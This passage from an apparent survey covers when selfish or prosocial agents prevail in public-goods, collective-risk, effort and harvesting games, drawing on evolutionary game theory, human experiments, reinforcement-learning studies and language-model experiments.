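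Their simplest case is "three in a boat, two must row". Let each rower pay 1 and let $F=2.4$. If neither of the other two rows, an agent that rows loses 1. If one of them rows, the agent's effort gets the boat moving, and it gains 0.6 by rowing. If both row, the boat moves anyway, and rowing costs the agent 0.2 more than it brings back. Prosocial agents always row and selfish agents never do, so when a share $s$ of the population is selfish, the average advantage of rowing is

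$$-0.2+1.6s-2.4s^2.$$

This is zero at $s=1/6$ and $s=1/2$. Below 1/6, selfish agents earn more because most boats have a rower to spare. Between 1/6 and 1/2, rowers earn more because they are often needed. Above 1/2, selfish agents earn more again because rowers too often waste their effort when no one else rows. The population therefore has a stable mixture at 1/6 and an invasion threshold at 1/2, the same pattern as in the earlier example with three agents and a river.

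The pattern depends on the multiplier:

| Multiplier $F$ | What happens |
|---|---|
| below 2.25 | Selfish agents spread from any starting share |
| 2.25 to 3 | Stable mixture and an invasion threshold |
| above 3 | Invasion threshold only |

Above 3, a rower gets back more than it pays whenever the boat moves, so free-riding no longer pays even when everyone else rows.

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, apply the same idea to the avoidance of a disaster. Each agent starts with an endowment, and contributors give up a fraction $c$ of it. If fewer than $M$ of the $n$ members contribute, everyone loses what they have left with probability $p$. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly $M-1$ of the other members contribute, which happens with probability

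$$G(s)=\binom{n-1}{M-1}(1-s)^{M-1}s^{\,n-M}.$$

Contributors earn more than free-riders when $p\,G(s)>c$, that is, when the chance of making the difference, multiplied by the risk, exceeds the cost. That chance is small when almost no one contributes, because the group will fail anyway, and when nearly everyone does, because the group will almost certainly succeed without any one member. It is highest somewhere in between, so as the share of contributors grows, it rises above $c/p$ and later falls below it, and the two types earn the same at both crossings. If the risk is too low or the cost too high, the chance never reaches $c/p$, and free-riders take over from any starting share.

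For groups of six that need three contributors, with $c=0.1$ and certain disaster if they fall short, the two points are at selfish shares of about 0.26 and 0.88. With an endowment of 100, the average returns are:

| Selfish share | Contributor | Free-rider | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 99 | 91 |
| 0.26 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 50 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 16 | 23 |
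| 0.88 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Rare selfish agents can invade, but they stop spreading at about 26% of the population and reduce its average return very little. At first they raise the average slightly, because six contributors are more than the group needs. Returns fall steeply later, mostly between 26% and 88%, where contributors earn more than selfish agents. If a shock raised the selfish share to 70%, the population would lose three quarters of its return, but selection would bring the contributors back. Selfish agents would take over only above 88%. In the five-player game with hidden types, by contrast, selfish agents earn more than the others at every share up to the collapse.

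According to Santos and Pacheco, increasing the number of contributors a group needs, $M$, makes cooperation harder to establish but leaves more contributors in the stable mixture. Cooperation also does better in small groups.

Pacheco and colleagues find that the threshold and the mixture appear only when the population is large enough compared with the group. If the whole population plays in a single group, neither exists, because free-riders get the same share of the benefits without contributing and so always earn more. Chance can help contributors. In Santos and Pacheco's simulations of 50 agents, which sometimes switched behaviour at random or made mistakes when copying others, a high-risk population spent most of its time with contributors in the majority, regardless of how many it started with.

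In both models, each type always takes the same action. A selfish learner could learn to contribute when its contribution is likely to decide the outcome, because it would then lose more by holding back. The share of free-riders in these models may therefore be lower than the share of agents with selfish values, and a population of only selfish learners could settle into the stable mixture.

### Do people contribute only while enough others do?

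*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) measured how people's contributions depend on those of others. Its 140 student subjects in Zurich played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group. Subjects stated in a table how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. These answers could affect their pay, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

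About 55% of the subjects were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Another 12% gave more as others did up to a point and then gave less, and the remaining 10% fit none of these patterns. The premise that many people cooperate conditionally therefore has good support.

The same subjects also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Average contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. Fehr and Schmidt's theory could explain the decline. With $a=0.4$, it predicts that nobody will contribute if free-riders make up more than a fifth of a contributor's groupmates, so one free-rider in a group of four is enough. If 23% of people are free-riders, about 65% of randomly drawn groups contain at least one. Fehr and Schmidt found a similar pattern in earlier experiments, in which 73% of 1,042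 subjects gave nothing in the final round.

Fischbacher and Gächter found a different cause. Most conditional cooperators match others only in part, and the average subject's table comes to roughly

$$\text{own contribution} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{others' average}.$$

If everyone followed this rule and expected others to repeat their last contribution, an average contribution of 8 tokens would fall to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8, and settle at about 1.7, even without any free-riders. In simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter replaced the subjects' varied rules with this average one, and contributions declined much as before, except in the last rounds. They conclude that free-riders only speed up the decline.

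Cooperation among such people decays even with no selfish agents, which is a problem for the idea of a critical number. Full matching would not solve this problem. If three agents always give the average of what their groupmates gave in the last round, and the fourth gives nothing, the three agents' contributions fall by a third every round. To tolerate a free-rider, agents must keep contributing in full as long as enough others contribute. The prosocial players in the five-player example do this, but Fischbacher and Gächter's average subject does not. Designers of artificial agents could choose such a rule, so the human evidence does not rule out a critical number for artificial agents.

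### Do language models?

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested five language models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The group must raise 120 units in total, which is 20 each if split equally. If it fails, all the players lose their savings with probability $p$.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk when they played with copies of themselves. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. This looks more like a habit of contributing a fair share than a response to the stakes. But the models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players that always gave nothing or always gave the maximum. The table shows the average number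 of units a model contributed over a whole game, with its contribution among copies of itself for comparison.

| Model | Partners give nothing | Partners are copies | Partners give the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

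Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less when their partners gave nothing, and almost nothing once the target was out of reach. This partly fits conditional cooperation, in which agents cooperate only while enough others do. But these models also gave less when their partners were generous, so they were closer to the 12% of human subjects whose contributions rise and then fall as others give more. Qwen did not fit conditional cooperation at all, since it gave most to groups that could not succeed.

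Groups with no margin for error often failed with even one unreliable member. Qwen often contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Five Gemini players giving 20 units each and one Qwen player giving 18 raise 118, just short of the target. Such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups never failed. Groups of Claude players could make up for Qwen's shortfall because they gave slightly more than their share. Qwen was not trained for its own reward, as a selfish learner would be, but its lapses show that the critical number of selfish agents depends on how much the others contribute beyond the minimum.

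Selfish instructions did not always produce free-riding. When the prompt stated that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at risks of 10% and 90%. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. At a risk of 90%, a selfish player whose partners are paying their share does better by paying 20 units to save the other 20. At 10%, that player would do better, on average, by keeping everything.

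Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate selection, with agents tending to copy those that earned more. Within any one group, a player that contributes less than another has a higher expected payoff, unless the group fails and the loss is certain. In a population of six, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to its groupmates. At a risk of 90%, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight. This can happen because, as in the five-player example, a low contributor earns more than its groupmates but is more often in groups that fail, which puts it at a disadvantage only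 when there are other groups to compare with. At low risk, Qwen won in populations of both sizes. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models, so the advantage of the fair-share player depends on which competitors are present.

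## The view that prosocial learners can displace selfish ones

An agent that cares about its partner acts differently from a selfish one, and its partner may act differently in response. If the agent gains more from that response than it gives up by being generous, prosocial agents can earn more than selfish ones and spread through a selfish population, even when they start out rare. This requires partners that can see what the agent values, learn from how it behaves, or choose whether to deal with it.

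### Care as a commitment

Economists study this possibility with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents act on their own values while selection depends on material returns, as in the theory of hidden types. In the early models, however, agents could see each other's values. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found that players who want to retaliate when harmed can do better than others, even if retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

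Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, applied the approach to altruism. In their game, two agents each choose an effort $x$, and agent $i$ has a material return of

$$x_i\,(m + k x_j - x_i).$$

If $k$ is positive, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. If $k$ is negative, the agents get in each other's way, as in the earlier fishing game, where $m=10$ and $k=-0.5$. Each agent maximises its own return plus $\alpha$ times its partner's, so it chooses

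$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,m + k(1+\alpha_i)\,x_j\,].$$

Suppose that $k$ is positive and an agent becomes slightly altruistic. For any given effort by its partner, it now works a little harder than would maximize its own material return. This barely lowers its material return, because returns are nearly flat around the best effort. The partner knows what the agent values, so it expects the extra effort and works harder too, since its own effort has become more productive. The partner's extra work raises the agent's return by more than the agent lost.

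The stable weight is the one at which the agent's values lead it to the effort that is materially best once the partner's reaction counts. Each extra unit of effort by agent $i$ raises its partner's effort by $k(1+\alpha_j)/2$. If both agents have the same weight, the two considerations match when $\alpha = k(1+\alpha)/2$, which gives

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{2-k}.$$

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton report in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that Possajennikov showed in 2000 that this is the only evolutionarily stable weight in the game.

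The weight is altruistic when $k$ is positive and spiteful when $k$ is negative. In the fishing game, the weight is −0.2. A spiteful agent fishes more than a selfish one, and its partner responds by fishing less. Selfish agents earn 16.00 from each other, while a spiteful newcomer among them earns 16.07. Once everyone is spiteful, they all earn 15.63. Visible values can therefore make selection worse for the group. According to Bester and Güth, the outcome depends on whether actions are strategic complements, where more effort by one agent makes the other want to do more, or substitutes, where it makes the other want to do less.

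### How much care pays

With $m=1$ and $k=0.5$, the stable weight is 1/3, and a population with this weight earns 0.469. A selfish invader whose type is visible earns 0.465, because its partners see that it will not work hard and reduce their effort from 0.75 to 0.73. If its type is hidden, they keep their effort at 0.75 and the invader earns 0.473. So the population resists selfish invaders only if it can recognise them.

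Altruists with this weight can also invade. When types are visible, a lone altruist among selfish agents earns 0.446, while they earn 0.444 from each other. Other weights lead to different results:

| Weight on partner's return | Two altruists | Altruist with selfish partner | Selfish agent with altruist | Two selfish agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.469 | 0.446 | 0.465 | 0.444 | Altruists dominate |
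| 2/3 | 0.490 | 0.441 | 0.487 | 0.444 | Bistability, threshold 49% selfish |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.510 | 0.444 | Selfish agents dominate |

In every mixed pair, the selfish agent earns more than its altruistic partner. But when the weight is 1/3, an altruist earns more than a selfish agent would with the same partner, so altruists spread.

Agents that value their partner's return as much as their own would be best for the group, but selfish agents displace them from any starting share. With a weight of 1/3 on the partner's return, altruists lead by less than 1%, which chance could easily outweigh in a small population.

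DiGiovanni and colleagues also found that the result depends on every agent responding to what its partner values. Agents that always put in an effort of 0.75 earn 0.469 among altruists with a weight of 1/3, exactly as much as the altruists do, so selection does not remove them and their numbers can drift upwards. They do not reduce their effort when paired with a selfish partner, so selfish agents can invade if these fixed-effort agents become common enough. If reasoning about a partner lowers an agent's payoff at all, altruistic values are no longer stable, and the only stable type always puts in the selfish equilibrium effort of 2/3.

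A penalty on reasoning can also favour values over fixed actions. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate one for each game it plays, but one with values can apply the same weight to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two versions of the effort game and incurred a penalty for each stored action. When the penalty was high enough, the populations came to consist of agents that placed positive or negative weight on their partner's return. When 90% of the games had a negative $k$, these values produced nearly the lowest total return of any outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learners may also develop such values, because training often penalises complex policies, but they did not test this.

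### Partly visible values

According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total return, can survive when types are fully visible, and that self-interested behaviour is robust when types are completely hidden. They also found that stable outcomes must still be efficient when types are almost fully visible, and selfish when types are almost completely hidden.

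The argument for efficiency relies on what game theorists call a secret handshake. Suppose everyone in a population defects. Newcomers can enter if they defect against the established agents but cooperate whenever they recognise one another. They earn the same as everyone else in most encounters and more when they meet each other.

Even rare recognition of a partner's values can destabilize selfish outcomes, but the recognition must be reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, describes Dekel and colleagues' finding that otherwise stable selfish outcomes can lose their stability if agents occasionally get a signal that fully reveals their partner's values. Pardo shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (in which any agent who alone changes their action gets a lower return) remains stable, no matter how often agents get the signal.

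The donation game illustrates the difference. Let prosocial agents give only to partners they take to be prosocial. They recognise a prosocial partner with probability $h$ and mistake a selfish one for prosocial with probability $e$. The average returns are then

$$R_P(s) = (1-s)\,h(b-c) - s\,e\,c, \qquad R_S(s) = (1-s)\,e\,b.$$

If prosocial agents never make the mistake ($e=0$), they earn more at every mixture of the two types, even if $h$ is tiny. If they sometimes do, rare prosocial agents lose more by giving to selfish partners than they gain from each other. When recognition is good enough, the population is bistable, with an invasion threshold of

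$$s^* = \frac{h(b-c)-eb}{(h-e)(b-c)}.$$

With $b=3$, $c=1$, $h=0.9$ and $e=0.1$, selfish agents take over only if they start above a threshold of about 94% of the population. Prosocial agents can therefore displace them from any starting share above about 6%. With $h=0.6$ and $e=0.4$, the threshold falls to zero and selfish agents always win.

Selfish agents could also learn to pass as prosocial. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving along with values. More sophisticated agents sometimes deceive less sophisticated ones about their values and intentions, but being sophisticated lowers their fitness. If deception fails, or the two agents are equally sophisticated, each sees what the other values.

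Heller and Mohlin find that in nearly all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If players can also punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable when the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the cost of extra sophistication divided by its chance of success, at the level of sophistication where this ratio is lowest. For example, suppose an agent in a prisoner's dilemma gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, and the extra sophistication needed to deceive costs 0.3. If deception succeeds a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. If it succeeds half the time, the effective cost is 0.6 and cooperation is not stable. Mutual defection is not stable either, because equally sophisticated agents see each other's values and can use a secret handshake to cooperate with each other. A population in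 which equally sophisticated agents could also deceive each other might behave quite differently.

### Choosing partners

Prosocial agents could switch partners instead of changing how they treat a selfish one. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, agents form pairs freely, and any two agents who would both do better together can leave their current partners. The model has no search costs, which probably makes it easier for prosocial agents to find each other than in practice.

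Purely selfish values can fail in this model because two selfish agents may be stuck in an inefficient outcome. Purely efficient values can also fail, because an agent that cares only about the pair's total is indifferent to how it is divided and has no reason to leave a partner that takes nearly everything. In the earlier example of two agents sharing a river, where one cleans and picks 2 apples while its partner picks 10, an efficient agent will accept being the cleaner every time. Taking a weighted average of the agent's own return and the pair's total does not solve the problem, because for any such average there is a game in which it is at a disadvantage. In pairs, reward exchange with $k$ between 1/2 and 1 is such an average.

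Two other combinations succeed when types are visible. Some agents put efficient play first, then maximise their own return as long as play remains efficient. If their share is too small, they can leave and split the proceeds equally with another agent of their type. Others are parochial, valuing only interactions with their own type and maximising the total return in those interactions.

When types are hidden, agents must choose partners by labels that may not reveal a partner's type. Agents of the first kind may then stay in bad partnerships, because they cannot be sure who would join them if they left. Parochial agents get nothing they value from other types, so this uncertainty does not stop them from leaving. They end up with partners who share their label, and they play efficiently and earn on average at least as much as any competing type, whatever their share of the population.

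This is a narrow form of prosociality, since parochial agents do not care about anyone outside their own type. It also rebuts part of the case for the invasion view, which relied on random matching.

### Teaching a selfish partner to cooperate

Prosocial agents can also succeed without seeing other agents' types or choosing their partners, if they meet the same partner repeatedly. McAvoy and colleagues provide the key evidence in a study of how two agents learn while playing a game together. Each agent has a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round. The strategy sets a probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four combinations of moves the two agents could have made in the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

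At each learning step, an agent considers a small random change to its strategy, of at most 0.1 in any one probability, and keeps the change only if it serves the agent's objective. A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff. The fairness-minded learner follows a rule that McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning. It tries to raise the pair's total payoff with probability

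$$\omega = \exp\left(-\frac{(\pi_X-\pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and otherwise tries to narrow the gap between the two payoffs, $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how much inequality it tolerates. With $\sigma=0.1$, the value used for the donation game, it pursues the total 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

McAvoy and colleagues paired learners with random initial strategies in the donation game, with $b=2$ and $c=1$, and let them learn until neither had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs, and nearly all their other runs ended in mutual defection. When one learner was fairness-minded, more than 99% of runs reached an efficient outcome.

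The fairness-minded learner can bring about cooperation even if both agents start by always defecting:

1. The payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total. It begins to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff.
2. The selfish partner is now ahead, and the fairness-minded learner adjusts its strategy to narrow the gap. Over time, it comes to cooperate more after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected.
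3. Once this difference is large enough, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating. For a strategy that depends only on the partner's last move, the difference must exceed $c/b$, which is one half here.
4. The selfish learner starts to keep changes that make it more cooperative, and both payoffs rise.

Two selfish learners that start by always defecting never escape. A selfish learner rejects the first step because it lowers its own payoff.

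The fairness-minded learner loses to the selfish type with fewer than about 20 learning steps but displaces it after about 60, because its losses come before its gains. At first, its selfish partner exploits its cooperation and has not yet learned to cooperate. Between about 20 and 60 steps, the outcome is bistable. Fairness-minded learners do well enough with each other to resist selfish invaders, but a fairness-minded learner with a selfish partner still does worse than two selfish learners do with each other.

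Once learning is complete, both members of a pair earn close to 1 if at least one is fairness-minded, while two selfish learners earn about 0.06 each on average. With these rounded figures, the fairness-minded type's lead is about $0.94s$, where $s$ is the share of selfish learners, so the lead disappears as selfish learners become rare. McAvoy and colleagues used the payoffs from completed learning to show that fairness-minded learners spread quickly from a share of 0.001. With the rounded figures, they reach one half after about 8 time units, but reducing the selfish share from one half to 1% takes another 109. The last selfish learners are hard to displace because their partners have taught them to cooperate, so they earn nearly as much as everyone else.

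This result is consistent with the theory of hidden types, which predicts a Nash equilibrium of the material game. A repeated donation game has many such equilibria, including both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Two selfish learners could sustain the same cooperation if they found it, but the fairness-minded learner has an advantage because it finds cooperation far more often.

McAvoy and colleagues helped the fairness-minded learner by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each game, usually to maximise its payoff against a selfish learner, although a single value of 0.25 led to similar results. The selfish learner was also naive, in that it never sacrificed payoff now to influence its partner later. The experiment therefore shows that fairness-minded learners can displace naive selfish learners. A selfish learner that planned ahead might be just as good at teaching its partner to cooperate.

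### Where the advantage disappears

McAvoy and colleagues ran the same comparison in other two-player games. Some of these games reward taking turns, where one agent cooperates while the other defects and then they swap.

| Game | Efficient runs, two selfish learners | Efficient runs, one fairness-minded | Result after long learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | Fairness-minded type dominates |
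| Prisoner's dilemma, turn-taking best | 5% | over 99% | Fairness-minded type dominates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, turn-taking worse than mutual defection | 3% | 20% | Fairness-minded type dominates |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% | Fairness-minded type dominates |
| Snowdrift game, mutual cooperation best | 25% | 98% | Fairness-minded type dominates |
| Snowdrift game, turn-taking best | over 99% | over 99% | Almost no difference |
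| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | Almost no difference |

In a snowdrift game, cooperating is the better choice if the partner defects, so one agent usually does all the work. In the hero game, both agents do best when they choose different actions, but each prefers a different way of doing so. In one version, the agents get 3 and 2 if their actions differ, 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Two selfish learners usually settle on a fixed split of 3 and 2, while a fairness-minded learner gets the pair to take turns. Fairness brings no advantage because selection depends only on the average return, which is 2.5 either way. With less time to learn, the selfish type does better in these two games because fairness-minded learners take longer to settle.

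Fairness-minded learners win where two selfish learners often get stuck, but gain nothing where selfish learners already do well. This pattern makes sense if their advantage comes from escaping bad equilibria.

The fairness-minded rule works only when it includes both the total payoff and fairness. In the donation game, a learner that optimizes only the total tends to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploits it. A learner that optimizes only fairness gets equal but often low payoffs. Combining fairness with the learner's own payoff works about as badly as selfish learning. In pairs, reward exchange at $k=1/2$, a common way to make agents prosocial, is equivalent to optimizing only the total, which failed here. In the effort game, agents that gave their partner's return full weight also lost to selfish ones.

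Some evidence suggests that people care about fairness when they learn. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without being told what their opponent was. Cooperation was equally profitable for the student against a generous program and an extortionate one, but full cooperation led to equal payoffs with the first and very unequal payoffs with the second. Cooperation started at 31% against both programs, then rose to 85% against the generous one but only to 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when students knew they were playing a computer, so people may not extend the same concern to artificial partners.

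Behaviour that looks irrational can change a partner's behaviour even if it involves no concern for others. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) compared learners that are more sensitive to payoff differences with noisier ones that more often switch to a worse action. In a snowdrift game, the noisier learner could earn more because, when stuck as the only cooperator, it often stopped cooperating even though this lowered its payoff, and its more responsive partner then started cooperating instead. In a prisoner's dilemma, the more responsive learner defected more and earned more. Unlike McAvoy and colleagues' learners, the agents in these games could not reward a partner for cooperating, because they chose only between cooperating and defecting.

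### An earlier result from stag hunts

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) showed that a single prosocial learner can help both members of a pair. In the paper's stag hunt, each agent earns 2 if both hunt, and an agent that forages always earns 1. If an agent that hunts alone loses 2, a selfish agent hunts only when it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. An agent that values both agents' returns equally also counts the harm to a partner left hunting alone, so it needs a probability of only 37.5%. It is therefore more likely to start hunting, which gives its partner a reason to do the same.

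Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if either agent is prosocial enough, the pair always learns to hunt together. In their experiments with reinforcement learners, making one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial in the basic game. In more complex games, the benefit was clear when agents had to wait for plants to mature before harvesting them, but small when the stag chased the nearest agent.

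Hunting together in a Stag Hunt is an equilibrium even for selfish agents, so a prosocial agent gives up nothing once it reaches that outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma, a prosocial agent's partner may exploit it. They also advise playing selfishly if the partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt. McAvoy and colleagues later dealt with the risk of exploitation by making the learner respond to inequality.

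### From pairs to groups

These results mostly concern pairs, in which an agent's response affects only its partner. In a group, an agent that stops cooperating with a free-rider may also hurt everyone else. McAvoy and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that each agent has less influence on the others in a larger group. They also tested populations of 100, in which agents still played in pairs but copied one another's strategies instead of experimenting with their own. In these populations, both types earned more as the share of fairness-minded agents rose.

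In the effort game, the benefit of altruism can shrink quickly as groups grow. Suppose each agent's return depends on the average effort of its groupmates, with $m=1$ and $k=0.5$ as before. In a larger group, an altruist's extra effort has less effect on each groupmate, so each responds less. The stable weight on the groupmates' total return falls from 0.33 in pairs to about 0.09 in groups of five and 0.007 in groups of 50. Selection in large groups therefore favours agents that are almost selfish, even when types are fully visible.

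Peysakhovich and Lerer found similar limits in stag hunts with five agents. When every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence on the group. In a game where everyone's return depended on the member who worked least, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. But a single prosocial agent made a large difference at the centre of a star-shaped network, where the other four played only with it.

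## How returns change as selfish agents are added

The three views predict different returns as selfish agents are added. On one view, selfish agents earn more than prosocial ones whatever share of the population is selfish. On another, the group's total return holds up at first and then drops. On the third, prosocial learners earn more even when nearly everyone else is selfish. In games such as Clean Up, where agents must learn to move, clean and harvest, no formula gives these returns, so researchers have to measure them.

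### Measuring the curves

The standard tool is the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among its groupmates. If prosocial agents cooperate and selfish ones defect, the curves show the returns $P_m$ and $S_m$ defined earlier for groups. The horizontal axis usually counts cooperators, so moving from right to left shows the effect of adding selfish agents.

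Researchers produce a diagram in four steps:

1. They train policies with selfish and prosocial objectives, or write a selfish or prosocial role into a language model's prompt.
2. They sort the policies into two types and check that the types behave differently.
3. They put the two types together in every proportion and play many episodes of each mixture.
4. They average the material return of each type in each mixture.

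Some studies create selfish and cooperative agents by changing what some agents can do or are rewarded for. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, created free-riders in Clean Up by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning. In a harvesting game, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left.

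Researchers can also use these measurements to fill in a payoff table for a meta-game, a simplified game in which each agent's only decision is which whole policy to use. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace this method to work around 2000 on bidding and pricing programs. Researchers can then apply the replicator equation to the table. The table covers only the policies they included, so a population that looks stable may still be open to invasion by another policy.

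A diagram compares an agent's two options beside the same groupmates. The group's total return with $j$ selfish agents among $n$ is

$$(n-j)\,P_j + j\,S_{j-1},$$

because each selfish agent has one fewer selfish groupmate than each prosocial agent does. In a large population that forms random groups, whether the first selfish agents can invade depends only on $S_0$ and $P_0$. Researchers can measure these with two mixtures: a group with one selfish agent and a group with none.

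### How many mixtures, and how much error

With two types, a group of $n$ agents has $n+1$ mixtures, or six for five agents and eight for seven. This count assumes that agents of the same type are interchangeable. If each agent's position in the game matters, there are $2^n$ arrangements, or 32 for five agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which some agents get larger rewards than others for the same apples or coins. It plots separate curves for the advantaged and disadvantaged agents, and both get higher returns from defecting.

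A table of every possible mixture quickly becomes impossible as types are added. Five agents drawn from three types can form 21 mixtures, while 16 agents drawn from nine types can form 735,471.

Returns also vary by chance. If an agent's return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across episodes and researchers play each mixture $K$ times, the measured gap between the two curves has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) played 225 episodes of each mixture in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, enough to detect a gap of about $0.18\sigma$ at the 95% level. *OpenSocialJax* has three runs per mixture, so a gap must be at least 1.6 times the standard deviation between runs to be detected at the same level.

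Small errors in measured returns can move the estimated threshold a long way. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.4, a selfish agent earned 8 from a prosocial partner. If a researcher measured 9 instead, the estimated threshold would be 0.25, and if they measured 7, it would be 0.5. In general, the error in the threshold is roughly the error in the gap divided by the slope of the gap where the curves cross, so the threshold is hard to locate when they cross at a shallow angle.

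Measurement noise can also make thresholds appear where none exist. Under Peña and colleagues' rule, each change of sign in the gain from selfishness can produce a mixture at which both types earn the same. A group of five has five such gains. If both types actually earned the same and the measurement errors were independent, the measured gains would still change sign twice on average.

Playing more episodes does not remove error from training. In one harvesting experiment by Willis and colleagues, five training runs with the same objective averaged a group total of 295 apples, with a standard deviation of 171. With a slightly more prosocial objective, the average was 540 and the standard deviation 45. Training outcomes may therefore vary most near a tipping point, where precision matters most. For their diagrams, Willis and colleagues took each type's policies from a single training run,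 so the 225 episodes measure those policies precisely but give little evidence of how another run would turn out.

### Shared orchards

In the harvesting games, apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and they never regrow in an area that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the whole group loses if everyone does.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) contains early diagrams of this kind, drawn from learned behaviour. All the agents learned to collect as many apples as they could for themselves, but only some used a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. The types differed in aggression, not in how much they valued others' returns. After 3,000 training episodes, agents that used the beam earned more in every mixture than agents that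 did not, so a single agent using it could invade a population in which no one else did.

The group's total return was highest when seven agents did not use the beam and the rest did. An agent removed from the game by the beam picks no apples, which gives the orchard time to recover. Aggression can therefore raise the total return up to a point, but selection would increase aggression beyond that point.

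Willis and colleagues compared types closer to selfish and prosocial learners, with selfish agents trained only on their own rewards and prosocial agents trained on a mix of their own and others' rewards. In a seven-agent harvesting game, the selfish agents typically picked the last apple in a patch, while the prosocial agents showed more restraint. The selfish type earned more no matter how many of its groupmates were selfish, and each added selfish agent lowered the group total. There was therefore no threshold, and the all-prosocial population did not resist the first selfish agent, which matches the invasion view.

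The same game also had a welfare tipping point when every agent was selfish, so the number of selfish agents can matter even when their share is always 100%. Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added others one at a time, training at each step. Groups of two to four selfish learners kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, but returns collapsed with five or more. An agent that over-harvests bears the whole future loss when it is alone, but only a seventh of it in a group of seven.

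Defecting also gave higher returns in every mixture in the harvesting game from *OpenSocialJax*. The paper separately tested one agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 with four running on other language models in this game. The prompts assigned no selfish or prosocial roles, but Claude was the most restrained harvester when it played with copies of itself. Five Claude agents earned 13.5 each, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for teams of the other models. When one Claude agent played with the other models, the team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams without Claude did, and Claude's return fell to the level of the others.

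Claude also stopped leaving apples to regrow. It wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." This is partly why one initially restrained agent made almost no difference to the group.

### Rivers

Cleaning a river gives a different result, because an agent that cleans may produce enough apples to benefit from its own work. In the river game from *OpenSocialJax*, a selfish GPT-6-Luna agent with four prosocial groupmates earned more than a prosocial agent did in the same position. With four selfish groupmates, the prosocial agent earned more than the selfish one, because no apples grow unless someone cleans.

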